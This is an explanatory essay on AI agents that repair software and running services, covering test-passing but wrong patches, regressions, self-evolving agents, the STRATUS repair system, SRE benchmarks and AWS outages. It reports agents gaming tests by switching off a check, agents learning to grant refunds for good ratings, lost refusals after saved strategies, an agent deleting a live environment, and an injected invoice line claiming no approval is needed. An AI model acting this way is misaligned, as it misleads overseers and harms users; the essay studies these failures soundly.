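The owner of a draft repair still has to decide whether it is correct, and the obvious evidence is that it passed its tests. Researchers in automated program repair call a patch that passes its tests "plausible", because it may still be wrong.

*Are "Solved Issues" in SWE-bench Really Solved Correctly?* (Wang, Pradel and Liu, 2025) gives an example from a mathematics library. The library should reject points with imaginary coordinates, but in one mode it also rejected ordinary points such as (1, 2). The developers corrected the check, whereas an AI tool switched it off in that mode. The AI tool's change removed the error message and passed the tests, but it also made the library accept imaginary coordinates.

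Wang and colleagues examined test-passing patches from three AI tools on SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real software problems. The benchmark ran only the test files that developers had changed when they fixed each problem. When Wang and colleagues ran all the developers' tests, 7.8% of the patches failed. They then had a model write new tests to compare each patch with the human fix, and 29.6% of the patches behaved differently. A difference isn't necessarily an error, so they inspected 77 of these patches by hand and found that 28.6% were certainly wrong. They estimate that about 11% of all the test-passing patches were incorrect.

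Software maintainers apply a stricter standard than automated tests do. In METR's *Many SWE-bench-passing PRs would not be merged into main* (2026), four maintainers reviewed 296 AI-written patches without being told who wrote them. METR, which evaluates AI systems, concluded that maintainers would reject about half of the patches that passed the tests, even after allowing for inconsistent reviewing. Some objections concerned style rather than correctness. The agents also had no chance to respond to comments, and the newest model tested was Claude Sonnet 4.5, so current agents may do better.

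Tests can also be too strict. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise* notes that developers often write tests for one particular change, and those tests may reject a different solution that works equally well.

A repair program that keeps trying until the tests pass is more likely to accept a wrong patch. Suppose the program can't find the right fix, and one wrong patch in 20 passes the tests. The chance that a wrong patch gets through is 5% with one attempt and $1-0.95^{10}$, or about 40%, with ten independent attempts. An operator can reduce this risk by limiting the number of attempts and keeping some tests hidden from the program.

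### How small regressions accumulate

A fix can cause a regression, which means it breaks something that used to work. If each of $n$ accepted fixes has an independent chance $q$ of causing a regression that nobody notices, the chance of at least one such regression is $1-(1-q)^n$, the same formula as for silent errors in a run of payments.

With a 2% chance per fix, the risk grows as follows:

| Accepted fixes | Chance of at least one unnoticed regression |
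|---|---|
| 10 | 18% |
| 25 | 40% |
| 50 | 64% |
| 100 | 87% |

An agent that gets one fix a week would have 50 fixes in about a year. Each fix might have looked safe on its own, because it had a 98% chance of breaking nothing.

The formula leaves out regressions that appear only when fixes interact, and 50 fixes make 1,225 pairs. Lin, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Harness Engineering*, found such interactions when they had an agent improve a coding agent's harness over ten rounds. The coding agent's completion rate on 89 command-line tasks rose from 69.7% to 77.0%. When they tested the changes separately, new memories added 5.6 percentage points, new tools 3.3 and new control code 2.2, while new instructions took away 2.3. The three gains add up to 11.1 points, but all the changes together gained only 7.3. On the 30 hardest tasks, the agent scored 63.3% with the new memories alone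 and 53.3% with all the changes, apparently because several of them each made it repeat similar checks.

The agent that made these changes was poor at predicting what they would break. Before each round, it listed the tasks it expected to fix and those it might break. It predicted 51.4% of the tasks that its changes fixed but only 11.1% of those that stopped working. Random guessing would have found 10.6% and 5.4%, respectively. A repair agent's predictions are therefore a poor substitute for rerunning the old tasks.

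Zhang (2026), in *AgentDevel*, treats each set of changes as a new software release and compares the result of every task before and after. These are four of the 11 rounds on a benchmark of tool use:

| Round | Tasks fixed | Tasks broken | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 38 | 4 | Accepted |
| 3 | 42 | 28 | Rejected |
| 7 | 9 | 15 | Rejected |
| 10 | 5 | 2 | Accepted |

Round 3 fixed more tasks than any other round and would have raised the total score by 14 tasks, but it broke too many that had worked. Together, the eight accepted rounds fixed 142 tasks and broke 25. Some of these changes may be due to chance.

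Rejecting such releases can slightly reduce performance on new tasks. In a test on web tasks, the version with this check broke 18 tasks during development, compared with 95 for the version without it, but scored 34.2% on new tasks, compared with 35.0%. An operator who looks only at average performance would have no reason to want the check. A customer who relies on one of the 95 tasks would, and so would a company whose staff have stopped checking work that the agent always used to get right.

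### Three changes to Claude Code

Regressions can be hard to trace even when people make the changes and review them carefully. In March and April 2026, users complained that Claude Code had become less capable. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* traces the complaints to three changes its staff had made around the model. The models themselves had not changed.

| Change | In effect | Purpose | Result |
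|---|---|---|---|
| Lower default for how long the model reasons | 4 March to 7 April | Shorter waits | Less capable answers |
| Deletion of old reasoning after an hour's inactivity | 26 March to 10 April | Faster, cheaper restarts | A bug repeated the deletion at every turn |
| An instruction to write less | 16 to 20 April | Shorter answers | Worse programming |

Anthropic had announced the first change in the product, and its tests had shown slightly lower quality and much shorter waits. Most users kept the new default, but many complained about the results. The company now calls the change the wrong tradeoff.

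The second change introduced a bug in Claude Code. Once a session had been idle for an hour, the software kept deleting all but the latest block of the model's reasoning, so Claude could go on editing files without a record of why it had started. The bug got past human and automated code reviews, several kinds of tests and staff use of the product. Two unrelated experiments made it hard to reproduce inside the company, and engineers needed more than a week to find and confirm the cause.

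The instruction to write less limited the text between tool calls to 25 words and most final answers to 100. It passed several weeks of internal testing. Engineers found a 3% drop on one test only after they used a wider set of tests and removed lines from the instructions one at a time.

Anthropic began investigating in early March and had resolved everything by 20 April. The changes affected different users at different times, so their combined effect looked like a vague, general decline. At first, engineers couldn't tell the complaints from normal variation in feedback. But they had a dated record of each change and colleagues who could explain it. An agent that edits its own harness every night could make far more changes, and there might be nobody who remembers the reason for any of them.

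### When a weaker model does the work

A system can also change its model without changing the harness. An orchestrator might switch to a smaller model because the usual one is overloaded, or send the smaller model the steps that look easy. This saves time and money, but the result may look the same to whoever asked for it.

Suppose the usual model misreads 2 invoices in 1,000 and the smaller one misreads 20 in 1,000. If the smaller model handles a tenth of the invoices, the overall error rate nearly doubles, to 3.8 in 1,000. An operator who doesn't know about the switch might spend days looking for a fault in the invoices or the instructions.

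Claude Code users have complained about something similar. According to InfoQ's *Anthropic Traces Six Weeks of Claude Code Quality Complaints*, some reported on Reddit that it passed work to the smaller Haiku model more often than they expected, and that only the detailed logs showed this. One pointed out that a person working with the agent can notice and correct poor work, whereas an automated pipeline may carry the error through several more tasks. These reports don't establish how often the substitution happened or whether it made results worse, and giving simple work to a small model can be sensible.

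Callers can judge that only if they know which model did the work, so each result should include the model's exact name and version. Callers should also be able to refuse a substitute. An emergency switch to another model needs a condition for switching back, or it will become permanent without anyone deciding that it should.

### Agents that improve at one thing and get worse at another

Self-improving agents can pick up unintended behaviour even from ordinary work. In *Your Agent May Misevolve*, Shao, Ren and colleagues (2025) had a coding agent save strategies from three rounds of programming tasks, then asked it to write harmful code. It refused 99.4% of these requests before it had saved any strategies and 54.4% afterwards. The share of requests for which it produced harmful code rose from 0.6% to 20.6%. The baseline had no saved text, so part of the change may come from having pages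 of programming advice in the context, whatever the advice was.

Behaviour can also change suddenly. In a simulation of customer service, Shao and colleagues tested an agent every ten rounds, and its behaviour was stable until round 60. Shortly before then, it had granted an unreasonable refund and received a high rating. The agent saved the episode and began to treat refunds as a way to earn good ratings. This was one simulation with ten test questions, but it shows a difficulty for operators, who might see customer ratings improve on their dashboard as the agent gives away more money.

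Shao and colleagues also wrote 40 cases in which an agent's memories of past successes suggested a bad shortcut. Agents using leading models took the shortcut in more than 60% of cases, and never took it without the memories. Because the researchers designed the memories to encourage the shortcut, these figures don't show how often agents would take one in normal use. Telling the agents to treat memories as references and decide independently reduced the average rate from 71.8% to 51.4%.

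Saved procedures can have the same effect. *Can Benign Skills Induce Misaligned Behavior in LLM Agents?* (2026) kept the model and system prompts fixed and refined the agents' procedures using feedback from harmless tasks. The agents then committed more safety violations when given harmful requests. The selection process favored procedures that completed tasks better, but did not check whether the agents would also use them on requests they should refuse.

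To establish that an update caused a failure, researchers need to know what the agent would have done without it. *SEABench* (Das, Viswanathan and colleagues, 2026) compares self-updating agents with copies that cannot update themselves, using the same 48 sequences of office and household tasks. In one example, a rule an agent learned in one task led it to disclose unnecessary access information in a later task, while the unchanged copy kept the information private. The self-updating agents completed more tasks in nearly every comparison, but they also had safety failures that the copies didn't have.

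*SEABench* doesn't measure how often updated agents fail in ordinary use, because Das and colleagues kept only safety tests that the unchanged agent passed, then revised the tasks to find cases where the updated agent failed. Kimi K2.5 was one of the models tested and also did all the judging. Operators could still use the same paired design by keeping an unchanged copy of the payment agent and giving both versions the same sample of invoices each week, including some that the agent should refuse to pay.

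### Controls on lasting changes

Most of the methods software teams use to manage changes also suit agents. The first step is to record each change separately. In the system that Lin and colleagues built, every edit has its own entry in a version history, with a note recording the evidence for it, the suspected cause, and the tasks it should fix or might break. The next round of tests determines whether the edit stays. The repair agent can't change the tests, the recording software or the model's settings, so it can't raise its score by disabling a check or increasing the model's reasoning time.

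Regression tests should cover tasks that already worked and show the result for each task, as in Zhang's system. Anthropic now plans to run a broad set of tests on each model whenever it changes Claude Code's system prompt. It will also test the effect of individual lines and introduce changes gradually if they might reduce the quality of answers.

A gradual release limits the damage from regressions that tests miss. Suppose a repair raises the payment agent's misreadings from one invoice in 500 to one in 50. If the repaired version handled a tenth of the 200 nightly invoices for ten nights, it would process 200 invoices and misread about four. After a full release, the agent would misread about 40 in the same time. If someone checks those 200 invoices, the chance of finding at least two misreadings is 91%, compared with 6% if the repair had left the error rate unchanged.

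Expiry dates are less common, but they suit workarounds well. A rule that allows day-old exchange rates during an outage could lapse after 24 hours unless someone renews it. Expiry also limits how many fixes are active at once, to ten if an agent gets one fix a week and each lapses after ten weeks. If each fix has a 2% risk of containing an unnoticed regression, the chance that at least one of those ten contains one is 18%. Without expiry, the chance would reach 64% after 50 weeks. The disadvantage is that useful fixes also lapse unless someone makes them permanent.

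Rollback is simple for a line of code or an instruction, but harder for memory. *Evolutionary Safety of Recursive Self-Improving AI* (2026) describes how an inaccurate summary can become the basis for new skills, whose apparent success then reinforces the error. Deleting the summary would leave those skills in place. Unless the agent records which memories and skills it derived from which others, the operator may have to restore the whole memory from an earlier date and lose everything useful learned since. Restoring an old model may be impossible if the provider has withdrawn it.

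### Which fixes could take effect without review

Agents will stay broken for longer if a person must approve every fix, and some automatic fixes are clearly useful. In *Self-Harness* (2026), edits that passed automatic validation raised one model's success rate from 42.2% to 53.9% and another's from 46.1% to 57.0%. Many of the edits were modest, such as creating a required file earlier or interrupting a long run of tool calls.

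The benefits may be smaller elsewhere. *Rethinking the Evaluation of Harness Evolution for Agents* (2026) found that sensible-looking edits often saved time on tasks the agent could already do but rarely helped it complete tasks it had failed. *Harnesses That Improve Themselves* (2026) warns that unrestricted editing can easily overfit the harness to its development tasks, which would make the measured gains misleading.

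Human reviewers can also be inconsistent and miss bugs. When METR gave maintainers human-written patches that their projects had already accepted, the maintainers approved only 68% of them. At Anthropic, reviewers missed the bug that deleted Claude's reasoning. People who have to approve dozens of small fixes a day will probably miss more.

An operator can compare the harm from waiting for review with the harm from releasing a bad fix. Suppose a fault makes ten runs fail each day and a review takes two days, so waiting causes 20 failed runs. Releasing the fix at once carries a 2% chance of a regression that breaks five runs a day for 30 days before anyone notices. That averages $0.02 \times 5 \times 30 = 3$ failed runs, so releasing at once is better. But if the regression causes wrong payments, and each does as much harm as ten failed runs, the average harm equals 30 failed runs. Review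 is then worth the delay if it would catch more than two-thirds of such regressions.

An edit's size is a poor guide to its risk, since Anthropic's instruction to write less was only two sentences long. Better guides are what the edit can affect, whether a test can check the result, and how quickly the operator could reverse it. Lengthening the payment agent's wait before a retry from one second to two affects little besides timing, so the change could take effect at once and be recorded in the version history. Letting the agent use stored exchange rates is just as short an edit, but it changes how much suppliers receive, and the agent may not be able to get the money back.

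## AI agents that repair running computer services

Companies also use AI agents to repair other software, such as online shops, booking sites and databases. Site reliability engineers, who keep these services running, distinguish mitigation, which gets a service working again, from root cause analysis, which establishes why it stopped. The agent's repairs are mostly the familiar ones (restart, substitute, roll back), but thousands of people may be using the system, so a bad repair can cause a second outage.

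### One incident from alert to closure

*STRATUS* (Chen, Pan and colleagues, 2025) describes a group of agents that repairs cloud services without human help. (A different team produced *MeshHeal*.) In one test, a configuration error made part of an application start the wrong program. Its containers ran normally, but almost every request failed. The middle column below follows that incident, and the last column lists ways the alarm could have stopped while the fault remained.

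| Stage | What should happen | How the fault could survive |
|---|---|---|
| Alert | Failed requests set off an alarm | Someone raises the alarm's threshold |
| Evidence | The agent reads logs and follows requests from service to service | An early restart wipes the state that would explain the failure |
| Diagnosis | The agent finds that the container runs the wrong program | It blames another service that only passed the error on |
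| Action | It corrects the configuration | It restarts the container, which starts the wrong program again |
| Check | It sends test requests | It checks only that every container is running |
| Closure | It reports what was wrong and what it changed | It closes the incident because the alarm has stopped |

After STRATUS's first attempt, all the containers were healthy, but 115 of 117 test requests failed. It therefore kept looking, found the wrong program and corrected the configuration, after which all 120 test requests succeeded. A system that checked only the containers would have closed the incident with 98% of test requests still failing.

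Removing the symptom first can still be right. Chen and colleagues point out that engineers usually investigate the root cause after restoring service, because users need the service back sooner. Moving work off a faulty machine helps even if nobody yet knows which part is broken. But the fault remains until someone removes it, and if the agent records only that the service has returned, the broken machine may go back into use.

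### How STRATUS divides the work

STRATUS has four agents:

- The detection agent looks for signs of failure.
- The diagnosis agent locates the fault and suggests a cause.
- The mitigation agent plans a repair and carries it out.
- The undo agent reverses a repair that has failed.

In STRATUS, ordinary code decides which agent runs next, while language models interpret the evidence and plan the repairs. The detection and diagnosis agents can only read from the system. The mitigation agent can change it, but a filter blocks commands such as deleting a whole namespace (a named section of a Kubernetes cluster), and where possible the agent first tries a command in a mode that changes nothing. The filter also blocks commands that wait for someone to type, which would have left STRATUS hanging and made up about a tenth of the commands it issued with GPT-4o.

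The diagnosis agent starts from traces, which record the path of each request through the application, and lists the services where requests failed. This narrows the search but can also mislead the agent. In another test, someone had reinstalled a hotel-booking application without a storage setting that its databases needed. The logs showed a refused connection to the directory that services use to find one another, so the agent spent several steps checking the directory's ports and network rules. The directory was running, but six databases were stuck waiting for storage.

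### The rule against making things worse

Chen and colleagues call their safety rule transactional no-regression. It needs a single number for how badly the system is doing:

$$\mu(s) = w_1|A| + w_2|V| + w_3|L|$$

Here $s$ is the state of the system, $|A|$ is the number of active alerts, $|V|$ is the number of broken service agreements and $|L|$ is the number of unhealthy machines. The weights $w_1$, $w_2$ and $w_3$ are positive, and a complete outage has infinite severity. If all the weights are 1, a system with ten alerts, three broken agreements and two unhealthy machines has a severity of 15.

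Each repair is a transaction of at most 20 commands. STRATUS saves the starting state, runs the commands and measures severity again. It keeps the changes if severity is no higher than before, and otherwise reverses them. Chen and colleagues illustrate the rule with made-up severities:

| Repair | Severity during the repair | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Move work off a faulty machine | 12, then 18, then 9 | Kept, at 9 |
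| Upgrade the software | 15, then 22, then 11 | Kept, at 11 |
| Install a faulty version by mistake | 15, then 24, then 30 | Undone, back to 15 |

Every transaction either leaves the system no worse than it was at the start or is fully undone, so severity between transactions can never exceed its starting value. Severity can still rise temporarily during a transaction, which many good repairs require. An upgrade, for example, may have to stop a service before restarting it.

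To make repairs reversible, STRATUS saves the current state of the affected component on a stack before each change. It undoes a repair by restoring the saved states, newest first. This suits Kubernetes, whose control loop then brings the component back to the restored state. STRATUS refuses actions it cannot reverse or replaces them with reversible ones, for example by moving a file to a backup volume instead of deleting it.

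The guarantee covers only the moments between transactions, so customers still experience the severity of 30 while the faulty version is running. It also depends on the undo being exact, which Chen and colleagues concede is difficult for data inside applications and for effects outside the system. Sagas have the same limit. Only one STRATUS agent may make changes at a time, but this lock doesn't stop engineers from making changes, so an undo could still erase their work.

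The rule protects only what the severity score measures. If an alert goes off because 5,000 customer orders are waiting in a queue, deleting the orders would clear the alert and lower severity from 1 to 0. STRATUS would count this as an improvement unless the filter recognised the deletion as destructive.

### Results on AIOpsLab and ITBench

Chen and colleagues tested STRATUS on two benchmarks that run small cloud applications and inject faults into them. *RIVA* (2026) describes AIOpsLab, the first of them, as a Microsoft Research framework with tasks in detecting, locating, diagnosing and mitigating failures. The second is ITBench. These are the success rates on the mitigation tasks, all with GPT-4o:

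| System | AIOpsLab, 13 tasks | ITBench, 18 tasks |
|---|---|---|
| The benchmark's own agent | 46.2% | 9.2% |
| STRATUS | 69.2% | 50.0% |
| STRATUS with one attempt only | 15.4% | 11.1% |
| STRATUS with retries but no undo | 23.1% | 50.0% |

With only one attempt, STRATUS did worse on AIOpsLab than the simpler agent. Its advantage came from undoing each failed repair and trying again, up to nine times. Retrying without undoing solved only one more problem than not retrying, probably because each failed repair made the problem harder for the next attempt. Thirteen tasks are too few for precise percentages, but a gap of six tasks is large. With retries, STRATUS took an average of 13.5 minutes and cost 88 US cents per AIOpsLab task.

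Removing the undo made no difference on ITBench because of how the benchmark scored repairs. In eight of the 18 problems, the injected fault disappeared when the affected part restarted, so STRATUS could clear the alert by restarting one part after another. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that restarting might not fix a lasting fault such as a wrong setting or defective hardware. If those eight were among the nine problems STRATUS solved, as their account implies, it solved only one of the other ten.

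GPT-4o is now an old model, so the percentages are weak evidence about current agents. The ablation results, which come from versions with a part removed, are more likely to still apply, because a stronger model can still choose a wrong repair and need to reverse it.

### What counts as a repair

Later benchmarks set stricter conditions:

| Benchmark | A repair succeeds if | Best repair rate |
|---|---|---|
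| AIOpsLab | Every service is up afterwards | 69.2% (STRATUS) |
| ITBench | The alert clears | 50.0% (STRATUS) |
| SREGym | The fault is gone and the system is healthy | 78.5% |
| SRE-Marathon | The symptom goes and stays away, before the benchmark itself removes the fault | 2.4% |
| Incident-Arena | The service works under new traffic, the repair lasts, and the agent has done no damage | 64.3% |

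The rates can't be used to rank difficulty, because the tasks, models and time limits also differ. Some repairs in the last column of the incident table would meet the first two conditions, which come from the summary in *Incident-Arena* (Fu, Drabla and colleagues, 2026). *SREGym* (Clark, Su and colleagues, 2026) adds that in both older benchmarks an agent could find and switch off the program that injects the faults, which doesn't exist in a real outage.

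SREGym has 90 problems, including hardware faults and failures with several causes. It can also add noise, in the form of brief, harmless disturbances such as a container that crashes and recovers. Clark and colleagues ran each problem three times:

| Agent and model | Correct diagnosis | Successful repair | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| STRATUS, Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 61.5% | 78.5% | 54.8% |
| The same, with noise | 51.5% | 61.1% | 39.6% |
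| Claude Code, Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 72.6% | 75.6% | 60.7% |
| The same, with noise | 62.6% | 76.3% | 53.7% |
| Codex, GPT-5.4 | 70.0% | 63.7% | 53.3% |
| The same, with noise | 59.3% | 61.9% | 45.9% |

Repairs often succeeded after a wrong diagnosis. For STRATUS without noise, the difference between 78.5% and 54.8% means that about 30% of the successful repairs followed an incorrect diagnosis. Sometimes the agent recognised a symptom and applied a standard fix, and sometimes it noticed that the failure persisted and tried something else. SREGym checks that the fault is gone, so these repairs were real. But an operator who read only the initial diagnosis would misunderstand the incident and might look for the cause of the next one in the wrong place.

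The agents treated the first plausible anomaly as the fault they were looking for. Sometimes it was noise, and in several cases the agent then found evidence of the real fault but disregarded it because it didn't fit the first diagnosis. STRATUS's rate of both diagnosing and repairing problems was 63.7% on those taken from the older benchmarks and 17.9% on the 13 problems of kinds new to SREGym. In one new problem, disk reads failed intermittently. STRATUS and Claude Code blamed the application's error handling in all their runs, and neither proposed checking the disk.

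Another group of problems reproduced the retry storms described earlier. In one, the application waited only 50 milliseconds for a connection and then retried up to 30 times, so a brief shortage of processing power caused a lasting overload. No agent identified both the retry settings and the capacity shortage. Clark and some of the same colleagues also worked on STRATUS, so these poor results were reported by people who build repair agents themselves.

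### The newest results

In a real control room, faults don't wait for one another. Tian, Bai and colleagues (2026), in *SRE-Marathon*, injected about 60 faults in an hour, with around six active at any time. The software called the agent every two minutes and gave it the history of alerts, but didn't tell it when a new incident had begun. Each fault was worth up to one point:

$$\text{credit} = \frac{a + ab + abc}{3}$$

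Here $a$ is 1 if the agent linked the fault to the right alerts, $b$ is 1 if it found the faulty part, and $c$ is 1 if it repaired the fault in time. Each is 0 otherwise, so the agent gets no credit for a repair unless it also completed the two earlier steps. The score is the average credit times 100, halved if the agent attempted a forbidden operation.

The best of ten methods scored 41.3, nearly all of it for linking and locating faults. A runbook, a fixed set of rules with no language model, came second with 33.5. No method repaired more than 2.4% of faults in time. One method left users with 50% more failed or slow requests than if it had done nothing, although it slightly reduced them when run with a different model.

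The test was harsh because each fault lasted only four to twelve minutes before the benchmark removed it, and successful repairs typically took about seven minutes or longer. In one run, Claude Code identified the affected service but tried two configuration changes that didn't help and a third change that the benchmark's policy filter rejected. Claude Code then rolled back the bad release two minutes before the benchmark removed the fault, too late for the repair to take effect. The models were Kimi K2.5 and GPT-5.6 Luna, on a budget of less than $8 a run, so stronger models might do better. Tian and colleagues also tested one agent under a lighter load. It handled 16.7% of faults from start to finish when there were five in a run, 6.7% when there were ten, and none in the marathon. Those runs differed in other ways too, so load may not explain the whole drop.

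Incident-Arena gives agents more time and tests newer models on more realistic software. Fu and colleagues built 20 tasks from three applications, including a working online shop and a business management system, and ran 3,000 trials with agents from OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI, Meta and Zhipu. Each agent had an hour and narrow permissions. After it stopped, a program measured errors and delays during three minutes of new traffic. The program also restarted the repaired service or triggered the fault again. It checked that the agent had kept protected data intact and changed nothing outside its task, so an agent that emptied a queue to clear an alert would fail.

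The best configuration passed 64.3% of its trials. With only 20 tasks, that figure could be off by as much as 20 percentage points in either direction by chance, but it is the best available estimate of how often leading agents in autumn 2026 could resolve a single incident within an hour, judged by a check that a superficial repair would not pass. The failures came from wrong diagnoses, incomplete repairs and unsafe changes.

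Fu and colleagues cite other evidence that a correct diagnosis isn't enough. In *R2Act*, agents chose an invalid recovery action for 39.5% to 62.0% of the incidents they had diagnosed correctly. In *DBA-Bench*, human database administrators safely repaired 93.4% of scenarios, compared with 17.9% for the best automated system. Agents can also reach a correct diagnosis without enough evidence to support it. *Cloud-OpsBench* (2026), a set of 754 recorded incidents, scores both an agent's answer and the evidence it gathered. According to Fu and colleagues, agents there identified causes with 76% accuracy but completed the chain of evidence in only 38% of cases.

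### What practitioners report

Alex Palcuie, a reliability engineer at Anthropic, described a similar pattern at the QCon London conference. In *Can Claude Fix Itself?* (2026), he says language models are superhuman at observing logs and traces but still struggle to tell causation from correlation. He also discusses how engineers can use them without weakening their own expertise. Palcuie has little reason to exaggerate the weaknesses of a model his employer sells, and SREGym's results are consistent with his assessment.

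The weakness matters because one fault changes many measurements at once. If a database slows down, requests fail, queues grow and memory use rises within the same minute. A model can find these changes in the logs much faster than a person. But to determine which came first and caused the others, it needs either knowledge of how the parts depend on one another or an experiment. The refused connection in the hotel-booking test was a real error that happened at the same time as the failure, and it led the agent to the wrong component.

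LaunchDarkly, which sells software for controlling releases and AI agents, uses agents for some of its own incidents. LaunchDarkly's *Stories from the Factory Floor*, an account by one of its engineers from September 2026, describes three of them:

1. A triage agent investigates each alert. If it is at least moderately confident that the problem is real and can be fixed, it writes a repair plan.
2. A validator agent checks the evidence and the plan against the original alert. It can approve, rewrite or reject the plan, and it refers rejected plans to a person.
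3. An implementation agent makes the approved change in a copy of the code and opens a pull request, which is a proposal to add the change to the main version. It asks the engineer on call to review it.

This is a company's description of its own system, not an independent test. Unlike STRATUS, the loop ends with a proposal, and the running service doesn't change until someone accepts it. Waiting for approval suits an urgent outage less well than the steady stream of minor alerts the team describes. The validator gives some protection against a wrong plan, but if both agents rely on the same logs, they may make the same mistake about the cause.

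Published evidence from live systems is still scarce. *Advancements in Cloud-Native Systems* (2026), a research survey, found that evidence for practices such as automatic repair and rollback of agents' actions came mainly from code repositories and test systems.

### Two outages at Amazon

Conventional automation, not an AI agent, caused the AWS outage of 19 and 20 October 2025, according to Amazon's *Summary of the Amazon DynamoDB Service Disruption in the Northern Virginia (US-EAST-1) Region* (2025). The automation maintains the network addresses of DynamoDB, a database service on which many other services depend. One program writes plans that list the addresses, and three copies of a second program apply the plans.

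1. One copy fell far behind while applying an old plan.
2. Another copy applied a newer plan and began deleting outdated ones.
3. The slow copy overwrote the newer plan with its old one. It had checked earlier that its plan was current, but that was no longer true.
4. The clean-up deleted the old plan, which was now in use, and DynamoDB's regional address had no entries left.

The deletion also left all three copies unable to apply another plan, so the automation couldn't repair its own error. Engineers restored the addresses by hand a little over two and a half hours after the outage began.

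Later that morning, another automatic repair took working equipment out of service. Load balancers, which spread traffic over many servers, were checking the health of new servers whose network settings hadn't fully arrived. The checks alternated between failing and passing, so the automation kept removing capacity and putting it back. Connection errors ended after engineers switched off the automatic failover. Amazon afterwards disabled DynamoDB's address automation worldwide until it could fix the fault, and planned to limit how much capacity a load balancer could remove at once. Each program had followed its rules, which didn't account for a delayed plan or a misleading health check.

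The second case did involve an AI agent, but there is much less public evidence about it. In February 2026, the *Financial Times* reported that AWS engineers had let Kiro, Amazon's coding agent, make changes to a system in December 2025. Its unnamed sources said Kiro had chosen to delete and recreate an environment, which led to a 13-hour interruption. Amazon blamed user error, specifically misconfigured access controls, rather than AI. It said the interruption affected only Cost Explorer, a tool for tracking spending, in one region, and that any developer tool or manual action could have caused the same problem.

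The two accounts are partly compatible, since overly broad permissions would explain how the agent was able to delete the environment and its judgement would explain why it did. Amazon is right that a person with the same access could have done the same damage. But an operator can't count on an agent to hesitate before deleting a live environment, which is a good reason to block such commands, as STRATUS does with namespaces.

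Clark and colleagues write that AI-generated code is already causing outages at major services. They cite a March 2026 *Business Insider* report that Amazon tightened its code controls after several outages, one of which the headline attributes to AI. One report can't show how common the problem is.

### Which incidents suit automatic repair

Automatic repair is most suitable for incidents that are frequent, well understood, reversible and independently checkable.

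Frequency matters mainly because frequent incidents provide more evidence. An incident that occurs twice a week produces 100 cases in about a year, while one that occurs twice a year takes 50 years to produce as many. Rare incidents also tend to be unfamiliar, and the agents in SREGym did worst on unfamiliar incidents.

If an incident is completely understood, an ordinary script may be enough. The runbook in SRE-Marathon beat most of the agents without using a model. An agent is more useful when the type of fault is familiar but the details vary, for example when any of 40 services might have received a bad release. The agent can search the logs to find the affected service, and ordinary code can then roll back the release.

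Whether a repair can be undone depends on the action taken as well as the incident. A check on the repair is independent only if the repairing agent cannot influence it, and it should test whether the service does what users need. Sending real requests after a restart is a much better check than waiting for the alert to clear.

| Incident | Suitable for automatic repair? |
|---|---|
| A new release causes errors | Usually, by rolling it back and sending test requests, unless the release has changed stored data |
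| A machine fails and others have room for its work | Yes, by moving the work, but someone still has to repair the machine |
| A queue of orders keeps growing | Adding workers is reversible, but deleting orders isn't |
| Disk reads fail now and then | Moving work away is fairly safe, but current agents are poor at finding the cause |
| Healthy servers seem to fail in large numbers | Only up to a fixed limit, because the health check itself may be wrong |
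| A service's addresses disappear across a region | No, because this is rare and the automation that should restore them may be the cause |

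## When automatic repair should stop and call a person

Some faults need a person however good the automatic repairs are. An orchestrator can recognise most of them by six triggers:

| Trigger | In the payment example |
|---|---|
| No recovery budget left | Two retries and the second provider have all failed |
| Unknown class of fault | The rate service returns an error code that matches no rule |
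| Conflicting evidence | One provider gives 1.10 and the other gives 1.07 |
| Irreversible next step | The agent is about to send €100,000 at a substitute rate |
| Repeat of the same repair | The agent has crashed and restarted three times this week |
| Change to the agent's own instructions or permissions | The agent proposes to accept old rates from now on |

When the budget has run out, the fault is unknown or the evidence conflicts, the system has no good basis for choosing another repair. For example, if the agent averaged the two conflicting rates, it would pay at 1.085, a rate that neither provider quoted.

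Automatic repair should stop and call a person when it would take an irreversible step, repeat an earlier repair or change the agent's instructions, even if the repair would work. Repetition is easy to miss because a recovery budget usually covers only one run. An agent that restarts successfully every other night never exhausts its budget, although it probably has a fault that restarting doesn't fix. The orchestrator therefore has to count repairs across runs.

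Ordinary code should check the triggers for calling a person wherever possible. AWS's *AGENTSEC04-BP02 Human-in-the-loop for critical decisions* advises against leaving the risk rating to a language model that reads the same untrusted material as the agent, because that material could influence the rating. For example, an invoice might contain the sentence "this payment needs no approval", which a rule based on the amount would ignore.

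### How much authority each repair needs

Calling a person can mean telling them about a repair or waiting for their permission. AWS's *AGENTREL02-BP05 Establish tiered human oversight and approval workflows* sorts actions by impact and reversibility into three tiers: autonomous, notify and approve. Repairs also need a fourth tier, for things an agent must never do to get a task finished. For the payment agent, the tiers might look like this:

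| Repair | Authority |
|---|---|
| Retry a rate lookup within the budget | Automatic |
| Restart after a crash, up to a daily limit | Automatic |
| Switch to an approved second provider | Automatic with notice |
| Use yesterday's rate where company policy allows it | Automatic with notice |
| Repeat a payment that may already have gone through | Approval first |
| Pay when two sources disagree about the rate | Approval first |
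| Edit the agent's instructions, code or saved procedures | Approval first |
| Widen the agent's permissions or raise its spending cap | Forbidden |
| Switch off a check that keeps rejecting the agent's work | Forbidden |
| Restart after a person's stop order | Forbidden |

The agent can ask a person to widen its permissions, but it can't widen them itself. Small adjustments within limits a person has already set, such as a retry wait of one to five seconds, don't count as edits to the instructions.

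AWS also describes standing approvals, in which a reviewer approves a narrow pattern once and later actions that fit it go ahead without a separate decision. For example, the finance desk might allow the second provider's rate for invoices under 10,000 euros until the end of the year. AWS advises against approvals without such limits because they remove human oversight from a whole class of actions.

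### When a review is worth its cost

A review takes someone's time, so the chance of an error has to be high enough to justify it. DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju (2026), in *Act or Escalate?*, derive the threshold from two costs. If the agent is right with probability $p$, a review costs $c_r$ and a wrong action costs $c_w$, the agent should escalate when

$$(1-p)\,c_w > c_r, \qquad \text{that is, when} \qquad 1-p > \frac{c_r}{c_w}$$

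Suppose a review costs $5 and a wrong payment costs $400. The threshold is 5/400, so the agent should escalate when the chance of error exceeds 1.25%:

| Chance of error | Average loss if the agent pays | Cost of a review | Cheaper choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | $2 | $5 | Pay |
| 1.25% | $5 | $5 | Either |
| 3% | $12 | $5 | Review |

An agent that is 98% sure of a payment should therefore ask a person, because the expected loss from a 2% chance of error is greater than the cost of a review. The threshold for asking also depends on the payment. In the original example, the overpayment of 2,804 euros would cost about $3,080 if the supplier kept it, so a review is worthwhile once the chance of error passes 0.16%.

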